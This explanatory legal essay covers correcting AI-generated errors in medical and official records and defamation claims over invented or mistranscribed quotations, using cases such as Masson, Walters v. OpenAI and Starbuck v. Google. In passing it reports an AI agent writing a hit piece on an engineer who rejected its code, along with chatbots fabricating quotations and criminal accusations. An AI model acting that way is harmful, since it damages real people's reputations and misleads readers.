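The doctor may reply that she honestly believed Mr Lund had stopped taking his tablets. Regulators protect professional opinions. Gloucestershire County Council's *Can my request be refused?* explains that the council will label a social-care professional's opinion as an opinion and add the person's view. Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises that an organisation does not have to change a third party's opinion just because the person disagrees.

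But whether Mr Lund said something is a question of fact. UK law treats data as inaccurate if it is incorrect or misleading about a fact, and the doctor's honesty doesn't change what Mr Lund said. Her view that he is unreliable with medication is an opinion and would be much harder to remove.

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice said that a candidate cannot use data protection law to correct his wrong answers afterwards, because the script accurately shows what he wrote. It added that the data would be inaccurate if someone mixed up the scripts and credited him with another candidate's answers. A transcript that puts a wife's words under her husband's name contains much the same mistake.

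Paraphrases are harder to correct. "Patient reports missing doses" would be fair to Mr Lund. "Patient reports not taking his medication" is misleading because it makes missed doses in one week sound like a continuing refusal. He should argue that the paraphrase is misleading rather than insist on a verbatim quotation, since clinical notes have never had to be verbatim.

Someone challenging a false statement in a record should also challenge any opinion based on it. Under the statutory text published by Better Regulation, when the UK regulator orders an organisation to correct inaccurate data, it can also require changes to opinions based on that data. That could include a later entry describing the person as uncooperative, if the entry relied on the false statement.

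### When nobody can check the recording

The leading US decision on disputed words in a government file concerns an untaped interview. In 1981 a State Department agent, Billy Hughes, interviewed a woman who had applied to join the foreign service. He reported that she had admitted falsely claiming a depressive condition to get disability pay. She denied saying so, and nobody else was in the room.

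The department checked her other claims against her official files and made small corrections. It kept both accounts of the conversation without deciding which was true, and added that it had no reason to doubt the agent. She sued to have the report removed. The D.C. Circuit ruled against her by seven votes to four in *Jane Doe, Appellant, v. United States of America, et al* (1987).

Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the majority that the Privacy Act requires fairness to the individual. She concluded that the department could be fair in these unusual circumstances by showing both versions and letting the file "reveal actual uncertainty". Chief Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, thought this let agencies keep potentially ruinous accusations without evaluating them. She argued that an agency had to correct or delete such material unless it could establish that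 keeping it was fair.

The majority's compromise is reasonable when two people sincerely remember a conversation differently. It is weaker for an AI-generated note if the doctor no longer remembers the appointment. Hughes stood by his account, but Mr Lund's doctor may only be able to say that she approved the draft, which would leave Mr Lund as the only witness who remembers what was said. The majority also criticised agencies that keep damaging information without investigating carefully when they could establish the truth with reasonable certainty. A federal agency that still has the audio should therefore listen to it before placing two accounts side by side.

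HIPAA does not assign a burden of proof. The provider decides whether its own record is accurate, and at Michigan the clinician responsible for the document normally made that decision.

The GDPR puts more of the burden on organisations. They must be able to show that they comply with its accuracy principle, and the ICO expects them to take reasonable steps to investigate and to be able to show that they did. The person seeking a correction may still have to provide evidence. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register, the Court of Justice allowed authorities to ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason. A person who sues in England would normally have to prove that the data is inaccurate.

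If neither side can establish the truth, the ordinary GDPR rules provide no clear answer, because Article 18 restricts use of the disputed data only while the organisation checks its accuracy. UK law is clearer for police forces, which must restrict the use of disputed data if they cannot ascertain whether it is accurate, and must tell the person before lifting the restriction. This would be a sensible model for hospitals and councils, especially if they destroyed the recording. But it could reward false denials, so they should still examine any other evidence.

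### Why the old words often stay

There are good reasons to keep a trace of the false sentence, even if Mr Lund wants it deleted. If his doctor changed his prescription because of it, a later doctor needs to know why. The ICO similarly says that a wrong diagnosis should usually stay in the file alongside the final finding. Mr Lund may also need the original text to prove in a complaint or lawsuit what the hospital wrote about him.

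These reasons do not justify leaving the false sentence where every reader will see it first. The hospital can correct the visible note and keep the old wording in its edit history. If it won't correct the text, it should put the annotation next to the disputed words.

An annotation can fail if staff don't read it. From 2015 to 2021, patients in Sweden's Uppsala region could attach comments of up to 500 characters to their clinical notes and share them with staff. Hagström and colleagues found that 590 of 1,655 comments concerned perceived errors or omissions. One patient denied having described a recent move and added, "I DO NOT HAVE AN EATING DISORDER!!" Staff saw a small symbol beside the note but had no legal duty to read the comment. A patient whose record system allows only comments should therefore also send a formal request for correction.

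### Copies in other systems

By the time Mr Lund objects, his insurer and a heart specialist may have the note. The specialist may have copied the sentence into her own record, where it looks like something he told her directly. One clinician at Michigan refused a correction, explaining that the disputed sentence "is copied in its entirety" from another doctor's note.

He should start with the organisation that created the error. Under HIPAA, the specialist can refuse to amend a note that someone else wrote, but she must amend her copy once the first hospital notifies her of the correction. If that hospital has closed, he can ask her to make the change directly. He should tell the hospital about every recipient he knows of, because it may not know who else is relying on the note.

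HIPAA also lets patients ask for a list of disclosures made in the previous six years, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the provider's own operations. Neither the specialist nor the insurer would normally appear on it, so Mr Lund may have to identify them from referral letters and bills.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must notify the recipients of that data unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also identify the recipients if the person the data is about asks. UK police must notify recipients too, who must then make the same correction.

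Mr Lund should ask for the specialist's file again a few months later. Correcting the note may not have changed a diagnosis code or a warning that someone created from the original.

### One correction under two systems

Suppose Mr Lund's appointment is on 1 July 2026 and the vendor deletes the audio and transcript after 14 days. He reads the note on 20 July and emails his request the same day. The table shows how the dispute might proceed at an American hospital and at a British surgery.

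| Date | US hospital (HIPAA) | UK surgery (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Receives the request. It has until 18 September, or 18 October with an extension. | Receives the request and restricts use of the sentence. It has until 20 August, or 20 October with an extension. |
| 18 August | Still considering the request. | Refuses to correct the sentence, because the doctor trusts her note. Adds a line recording his objection. |
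| 24 August | Still considering the request. | Receives his complaint, with pharmacy records and his wife's account. It must acknowledge this by 23 September. |
| 14 September | Refuses, on the ground that the note is accurate and complete. | The doctor accepts that she does not remember his words. The surgery agrees to a fuller annotation. |
| 21 September | Receives his statement of disagreement. | Sends the annotation to the specialist. |
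| 5 October | Sends him its rebuttal and links all four documents to the note. | No further action, unless he complains to the ICO. |

The American hospital might have been more generous and the British surgery less so. In either country, a useful annotation would read:

"The patient, Mr Lund, disputed this sentence on 20 July 2026. Software drafted the sentence and Dr Shaw approved it. Mr Lund states that he missed his tablets for one week in June while away, and his wife supports this. The audio was deleted on 15 July, and Dr Shaw does not remember Mr Lund's exact words."

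## Defamation and other claims over invented quotations

Correcting a file does not compensate someone who lost a job over the original. People who want compensation for words they never said usually think first of defamation, the legal claim for a false statement that damages a person's reputation. It works best when a newspaper or website has published the words, and badly when they appear in court papers, police reports or medical notes, whose writers the law protects.

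Suppose a fire damages a bakery in an American town, and a local news site interviews Mr Boyd, who worked the night shift. He tells the reporter, "I never left that oven on." The transcription software drops the word "never", and the site quotes him as saying, "I left that oven on." The bakery's owner reads the article and dismisses him.

### What Mr Boyd has to prove

The elements of defamation vary a little between US states. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court ruling on a suit over chatbot output, lists five. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party and refer to the claimant. The third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the claimant must suffer injury. Mr Boyd will normally also have to show that the quotation was false and that the publisher was at fault.

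Publication in this sense requires only one reader other than the person the statement is about. An email to one colleague can be enough, so meeting software that sends its transcript to everyone on the invitation may publish a false line within minutes. Some states, including Georgia, make an exception for messages between people in the same organisation who have reason to receive them.

The statement must also identify the claimant. A transcript that names Mr Boyd clearly does, and one that labels him only as "Speaker 2" might, if readers can work out who was on shift that night.

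Many false quotations fail the next test because they are not defamatory. Saying that a baker left an oven on suggests that he is careless at his trade, which is a classic kind of defamatory meaning. But the note that Mr Hale had "given up since his mother's death" would mostly make readers feel sorry for him. A false report of suicidal thoughts can harm a parent far more than an insult would, yet a court could decide that it does not lower her in the eyes of reasonable people.

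### When an altered quotation counts as false

The leading US case on altered quotations is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Masson sued over six passages that her article placed in quotation marks. RCFP, a US press-freedom group, says none of them matched anything in more than 40 hours of recordings. Malcolm answered that she had not taped every conversation and had made notes of the others.

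Masson wanted any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax to count as false. The court thought this unworkable, because reporters who reconstruct speech from notes nearly always alter something. It held that altered words are false only if the alteration materially changes the statement's meaning. It also rejected a lower court's view that a quotation is protected if it is a rational interpretation of what the speaker said, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's words, not the writer's interpretation.

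The court described two ways a made-up quotation can injure the person quoted. It can attribute a damaging fact to them, such as by having them admit to a crime. It can also make them look bad for having said such a thing, even if it asserts nothing about them. On one tape, Masson had called himself "much too junior" for senior analysts to be seen with, while the article quoted him as saying they considered him an "intellectual gigolo". The court left that passage and four others for a jury, but found no material change in the sixth, about why he had changed his name.

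Masson eventually lost his case. MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that the jury in a second trial found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had written them recklessly.

The test works just as well for a mistake that software made:

| What the person said | What the text says | Material change? | Defamatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not, er, I'm not sleeping great." | "I'm not sleeping great." | No | No |
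| "I never left that oven on." | "I left that oven on." | Yes | Yes |
| "Do I need to have an attorney here?" | "But I need to have an attorney here." | Yes | No |
| "I can't do another night like that." | She reported suicidal thoughts. | Yes | Doubtful |
| Nothing. A resident spoke. | Harbour master: "We knew the wall was unsafe." | Yes | Yes |

A low word error rate would not help the news site, because one dropped word is enough to fail the test.

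If the news site showed that Mr Boyd really did leave the oven on, that should not make the quotation true. LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel* summarises a later federal appeal about a television programme that showed a preacher apparently boasting about his wealth, when he was speaking as an imaginary character in a sermon. The trial court compared the clip with the preacher's actual wealth and found it substantially true. The appeal court held that the clip should have been compared with what he had said in the sermon. Evidence about the oven could still reduce Mr Boyd's damages, because if he caused the fire, he had less reputation to lose on that point.

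The way a text is presented also affects whether readers take its quotations as real speech. Nothing in Malcolm's article suggested that the quotations were anything else. A page headed "machine transcript, not checked" suggests that the words may not be exact, though speaker names and a time beside every line make it look like a faithful record. An AI-generated note without quotation marks is even harder to judge, because readers expect a summary to paraphrase.

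### Invented quotations in the news

Journalists have published quotations that AI made up, in some known cases more deliberately than in others. In April 2023 the German magazine Die Aktuelle promised readers an interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had written the answers. The publisher dismissed the editor and later paid the family €200,000. In Wyoming in 2024, a reporter for the Cody Enterprise resigned after a journalist at a rival paper noticed odd quotations in his stories, including some attributed to the state's governor, and traced them to AI.

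The news site Ars Technica made the same mistake while covering AI. On 13 February 2026 it ran a story about an AI agent that had written a hit piece on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who rejected the agent's code. Two days later it replaced the story with an apology. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says the article contained quotations from an AI tool, "attributed to a source who did not say them". The editors checked recent work, found no other cases and said this appeared to be an isolated incident. The site then fired the senior AI reporter who had co-written the piece, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The OECD's incident database entry, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), names the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code.

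Ars Technica had a written policy against this and a staff that knew the risk well. A smaller newsroom with neither is unlikely to do better, and fewer people may notice its mistakes.

AI assistants also present false quotations directly to readers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, in 31%. The BBC had used the same approach alone in December 2024 and found that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article.

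Both studies tested assistants that better models have since replaced. The assistants also worked from written articles that contained the exact quotations. Transcribing a noisy recording is harder because the software must first work out what was said.

### Fault and serious harm

Under the US Constitution, how much fault a defamation claimant must prove depends on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice has little to do with spite. A publisher is reckless if it published despite serious doubts about the statement's truth.

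A reporter who trusts a transcript without playing the recording is careless, but a public figure who sued her for defamation would usually lose. The claim is stronger if she had reason to doubt the transcript. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper accused a candidate for judge of using dirty tricks, and nobody at the paper listened to a tape he had supplied of a key conversation. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the paper, partly because a jury could infer that its staff had avoided learning the truth. A misquoted politician should therefore promptly deny the quotation and ask the editor to play the audio.

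Each state sets its own standard for private people such as Mr Boyd, and most require only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. His case for negligence is strong because the reporter had the recording, the quotation was an apparent confession, and she could have checked it in a few seconds. If the story concerns a public matter, negligence alone lets him recover only for harm he proves. He must also show actual malice to get punitive damages or presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of loss.

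In England and Wales, by contrast, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and the publisher has to prove that the statement was substantially true. The claimant's main hurdle is section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, which requires that the publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the actual effect of the words and not just on how bad they sound. A dismissal letter that quotes the article would be excellent evidence of that effect. A business must show serious financial loss.

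An English newspaper can also defend itself by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. It would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable if it had printed a confession in quotation marks without listening to the recording.

England allows one year from publication to sue for defamation, and most US states allow one to three years. Someone who first reads a ten-year-old case file may be too late, although some states start the period later if the person had no way of seeing the document.

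### The publisher and the employer

Anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as responsible for it as the person who first made it, so the news site cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. The site is the obvious defendant because its employee chose the quotation and could have checked it, and because it probably has insurance for this kind of claim.

An employer is normally liable for what its staff publish in the course of their work, so Mr Boyd can sue the company that owns the site as well as the reporter. The same rule applies when an HR manager circulates a false transcript of a disciplinary meeting, but the employer then has a much better defence, because the law gives people some freedom to share information about staff with those who need it.

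### The software maker and Walters v. OpenAI

Suing the company that made the software is harder. In the best-known case, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

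The claim failed on three grounds, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions industry-leading. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice.

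Walters also conceded that he had suffered no loss. According to ABA Journal, he could not get punitive damages either, because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it settles little. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects harder cases to involve readers who relied on the output and passed it on.

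A false transcript could easily be one of those. Riehl knew he was reading a chatbot's output, but the bakery's owner thinks he is reading Mr Boyd's words, and a social worker who opens an old file may not know that software wrote any of it. Mr Boyd also lost his job, so he can prove damage.

A claimant could also have better evidence of negligence, because researchers have published tests of specific precautions. Barański and colleagues, for example, found that a good voice detector stopped Whisper from inventing text in nearly all recordings without speech. The claimant could ask why a company sold a transcription tool without one. But a voice detector would not have kept the word "never" in the transcript of Mr Boyd's interview, and he would need an expert to identify a precaution that would have.

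### Later suits over AI statements

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six US defamation suits over AI output in about two years. In February 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in *Defamation in the AI Era* that early results favoured AI developers. Two American judges have since let claims against Google go ahead.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims of sexual assault and criminal convictions. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck alleges that he began complaining publicly in 2023 and that Google's legal department received two letters from him shortly before the statements appeared. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, had suggested that continuing after such notice might be enough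 to show actual malice, which depends on what people at the company knew, not on anything in the AI.

Parts of Starbuck's case rest on the chatbot's own output. According to the complaint, it "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and being engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck calls the AI a habitual liar and then asks the court to believe it. Adams kept both allegations because a Delaware claim only has to be possible at this stage, not probable. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory, which Adams herself called sensational. The theory will probably not survive the exchange of evidence unless Google's records support it. A language model can give a fluent answer about its usage figures even if it has no access to them.

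Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta and later dropped it.

James Keene, an author whose work as an FBI operative became the television series "Black Bird", is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, said he was serving life for the murders of three women. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint of 14 October, which alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 and that false statements continued until late September 2026. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice.

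A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, may have the most promising claim because it can point to lost customers. Some told the company they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over its sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge ruled in January 2026 that it had asked too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If the state court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company may have to prove only negligence.

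In a preliminary ruling, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams (UTS (2026)). *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the software had confused the publishers with other companies. A transcript makes a similar error when it puts one speaker's words under another's name. The court issued a temporary injunction and held that statements in these AI Overviews do not have free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. ASIS International reports that Google said it would appeal.

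None of these cases has produced a final judgment against an AI company. They also help Mr Boyd less than they seem to. A search summary can repeat a false claim to new readers after a complaint that may have alerted the company. Transcription software usually makes a given mistake once, in a file that its maker may never look at, and the news site is the one that keeps publishing the mistake after a complaint.

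### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) is the reason Americans can rarely sue a social network over a user's post. It prevents courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But it does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. This seems right for a chatbot, which generates its own sentences. When Google moved to dismiss Starbuck's case, it argued only about damages, publication and malice, and accepted for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. It did not rely on Section 230, so Adams did not have to decide whether the law protects AI-generated content.

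In *Bouck*, a court accepted at an early stage that a platform's generative AI tools could make the platform a creator of unlawful content (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). The ruling does not bind other courts, and an appeal court might disagree.

Transcription is a harder case than a chatbot because most of the words come from somebody else. If a man slanders his neighbour in a video and the captions repeat him accurately, the captioning service has a good argument that he provided the information. It has no such argument for a sentence that the software made up during a pause. A wrong speaker label falls in between, because a person spoke the words but the software created the false claim that Ms Doyle said them.

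The news site might also invoke Section 230, arguing that the software company provided the false quotation and the site only passed it on. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who reposted another person's defamatory article online. But a reporter who picks a line from a transcript, puts it in quotation marks and builds a story around it has helped create the content. The argument therefore seems unlikely to succeed, and it could not protect a printed newspaper.

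### What warnings do

AEI notes that OpenAI tells users in its terms that output "may not always be accurate" and that they must evaluate it. Such warnings helped OpenAI in the Walters case, both on whether a reader would take the output as fact and on whether the company had been careful.

Google has made the same argument about its search summaries. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company told the Illinois court that the disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that an AI Overview conveyed facts. That is hard to reconcile with Google's decision to present the summaries as answers at the top of the page. So far the argument has not ended either case. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and Adams would not assume that the people who read about Starbuck had seen one.

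Delaware law also differs from Georgia law because a claimant in Delaware does not have to show that the reader believed the statement. Proof that a particular user was sceptical is therefore less useful to a company there.

A warning on transcription software usually doesn't reach the people who read the resulting article. The reporter sees "AI can make mistakes" when she opens the program, but Mr Boyd's employer reads only the article. The warning still helps the software maker, because the company told its customer to check the text. But it hurts the news site, because Mr Boyd's lawyer can show the jury that the reporter was told to check and did not.

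A news site could pass the warning on to readers by labelling the quotation as unchecked machine output. Few editors would print a confession labelled that way, and their reluctance is a good reason not to print it unlabelled.

### Privileges

A privilege protects a speaker even when the statement is false and damaging. Absolute privilege applies however badly the speaker behaved. Qualified privilege protects honest statements to people with a proper reason to receive them.

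Statements made in court cases generally have absolute privilege if they have some connection with the case. This covers what judges, lawyers, parties and witnesses say in documents as well as in testimony. The rule exists because witnesses would hold back if they feared a lawsuit from whoever lost. If the council files a statement that Ms Reid reported suicidal thoughts, she cannot sue the social worker for defamation over it, even if the social worker never read the note. She has to contest the statement in the family court.

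Court reporters have less protection from other kinds of claim. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the US Supreme Court refused a reporter the absolute immunity that judges have. The reporter had failed to produce a transcript, which delayed a convicted man's appeal for years. A reporter who certifies a machine's draft without listening to the recording may not have that immunity either.

Police reports are privileged almost everywhere, although US states differ on whether the privilege is absolute. English courts give absolute privilege to statements made for a criminal investigation. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many claims against the US government, but not for libel.

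Journalists have a related protection for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings and records. If a fire investigator's official report misquoted Mr Boyd and the news site repeated the line, naming the report as its source, he would probably lose a claim against the site because it accurately reported what the document said. This defence is less certain for an uncertified transcript that a court supplied "for information only".

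Medical notes, social-work files and personnel records usually have qualified privilege. The privilege can cover, for example, a doctor who writes to a specialist about a patient, or a manager who tells the company's owner what an employee admitted. In England a careless writer keeps the privilege unless she acted with malice, which usually means that she did not believe what she wrote. Many US states similarly require the claimant to show that the writer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The writer can also lose the privilege by sending the statement to people who had no need for it.

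This means private people sue on nearly the same terms as celebrities. A manager who honestly trusts an AI transcript has not acted with malice, and it is easier for her to trust it if she does not check it. But once Ms Ortiz has written to her employer to say that she said "didn't" and to ask it to play the recording, a manager who sends the uncorrected transcript to a new recipient without listening will find it harder to claim an honest belief.

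### Other routes

False light is a privacy claim that many US states recognise, but New York, Texas and English law do not. It covers false impressions that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if they are not defamatory. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a reporter wrote about a widow as though he had met her, but she had not been home when he visited. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour. A newspaper that invented a grieving mother's words could lose in the same way. But the claimant must generally show that the statement reached the public at large, which rules out claims over nearly every medical or social-work file.

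German law gives more protection to people who have been misquoted. In 1973, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an invented interview. Attributing made-up statements to her was wrongful whether or not they made her look bad.

Negligence is a better fit when a false note leads to physical harm. If the record reads "Continue tacrolimus" after the doctor and patient agreed to stop it, and the drug injures the patient, she has an ordinary malpractice claim. She does not have to argue that she was misquoted, and the doctor's privilege against defamation suits is not a defense.

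Courts are more reluctant to award damages in negligence for lost reputation or distress. England makes an exception for job references. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care in writing a reference, so a former employee can sue over a careless one without proving malice. A reference that repeats a false admission from a meeting transcript could come within that rule. In *JD v East Berkshire* (2005), however, the Lords held that doctors owed no duty of care to parents they wrongly suspected of harming their children, because such a duty could conflict with protecting the child.

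Data protection law avoids several of these obstacles in the EU and the UK. A person can ask for the correction of inaccurate data whether or not it is defamatory, and can seek compensation for damage that a breach caused, including distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, though the person must prove it happened. Journalism has broad exemptions, so this route suits disputes with hospitals, councils and employers better than those with newspapers.

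The Austrian privacy group noyb has used the same law against a chatbot. In 2024 it complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. In March 2025 it filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, alongside correct details about his family and home town. The group asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and change its model.

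OpenAI had difficulty correcting its model's output about Mr Holmen because a model has no single entry for him that someone can edit. A hospital can't use that excuse for leaving a false line in a patient's note, because a clerk can open the file and change it.

A correction is often more useful than a lawsuit because it is faster and reaches some of the people who read the original. In many US states, a claimant who does not request a correction loses the chance to recover some damages, as Walters did. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also stresses that the only reader in that case admitted he had not believed the output, so a correction would have changed nobody's mind. In Mr Boyd's case, there are people to persuade, starting with the man who dismissed him.

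A request for a correction also puts the site on notice, so he should make it in writing and ask the site to keep the audio. Adams notes that courts have treated a refusal to retract as possible evidence of actual malice.

### How Mr Boyd's case would probably end

Mr Boyd reads the article on Tuesday morning and emails the editor. The reporter plays the recording and hears the word "never". By evening the site has changed the quotation and added a note explaining the mistake. Mr Boyd sends the note to the bakery, which has already hired someone else.

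He finds another job after ten weeks, having lost $8,500 in wages at $850 a week. He is a private person, the recording proves that the quotation was false, and the quotation portrayed him as careless at work. He would probably win on negligence because the site had the audio and did not check it. The quick correction makes actual malice very hard to show, so he can expect compensation for his lost wages and some distress, but no punitive damages.

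A trial would make little sense. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and 22 hours of work at $400 an hour would cost him $8,800. Most states also let publishers ask for early dismissal of suits over public matters, and a claimant who loses at that point may have to pay the publisher's legal fees. The site also has reason to avoid court, because its own recording contradicts its article. Its insurer would probably settle for the lost wages and perhaps several thousand dollars more.

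He would probably get nothing from the software maker, which warned its customer and never saw the sentence. He would have little chance against the bakery either, because most American employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason, including a mistaken one, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it.

If the editor had listened to the recording and left the quotation online, the site would have been publishing words that its editor knew to be false. Mr Boyd could then seek punitive damages, and a lawyer might take the case for a share of the winnings.

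In England, his dismissal would help him prove serious harm, and he would not need to show that the reporter was careless. The publisher could make a formal offer of amends, which means a correction, an apology and compensation. Courts often reduce the damages by a third or more when a publisher does this promptly. The loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, which adds pressure on both sides to settle.

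The result would be different if the sentence had never reached the news. Suppose the bakery had recorded its own interview with Mr Boyd, and the same software had dropped the same word. A manager sends the transcript to the owner and the insurer, who both believe it, and Mr Boyd loses the same job and the same $8,500. Qualified privilege would probably defeat his claim, because the manager honestly trusted the transcript and sent it to people who needed to know.
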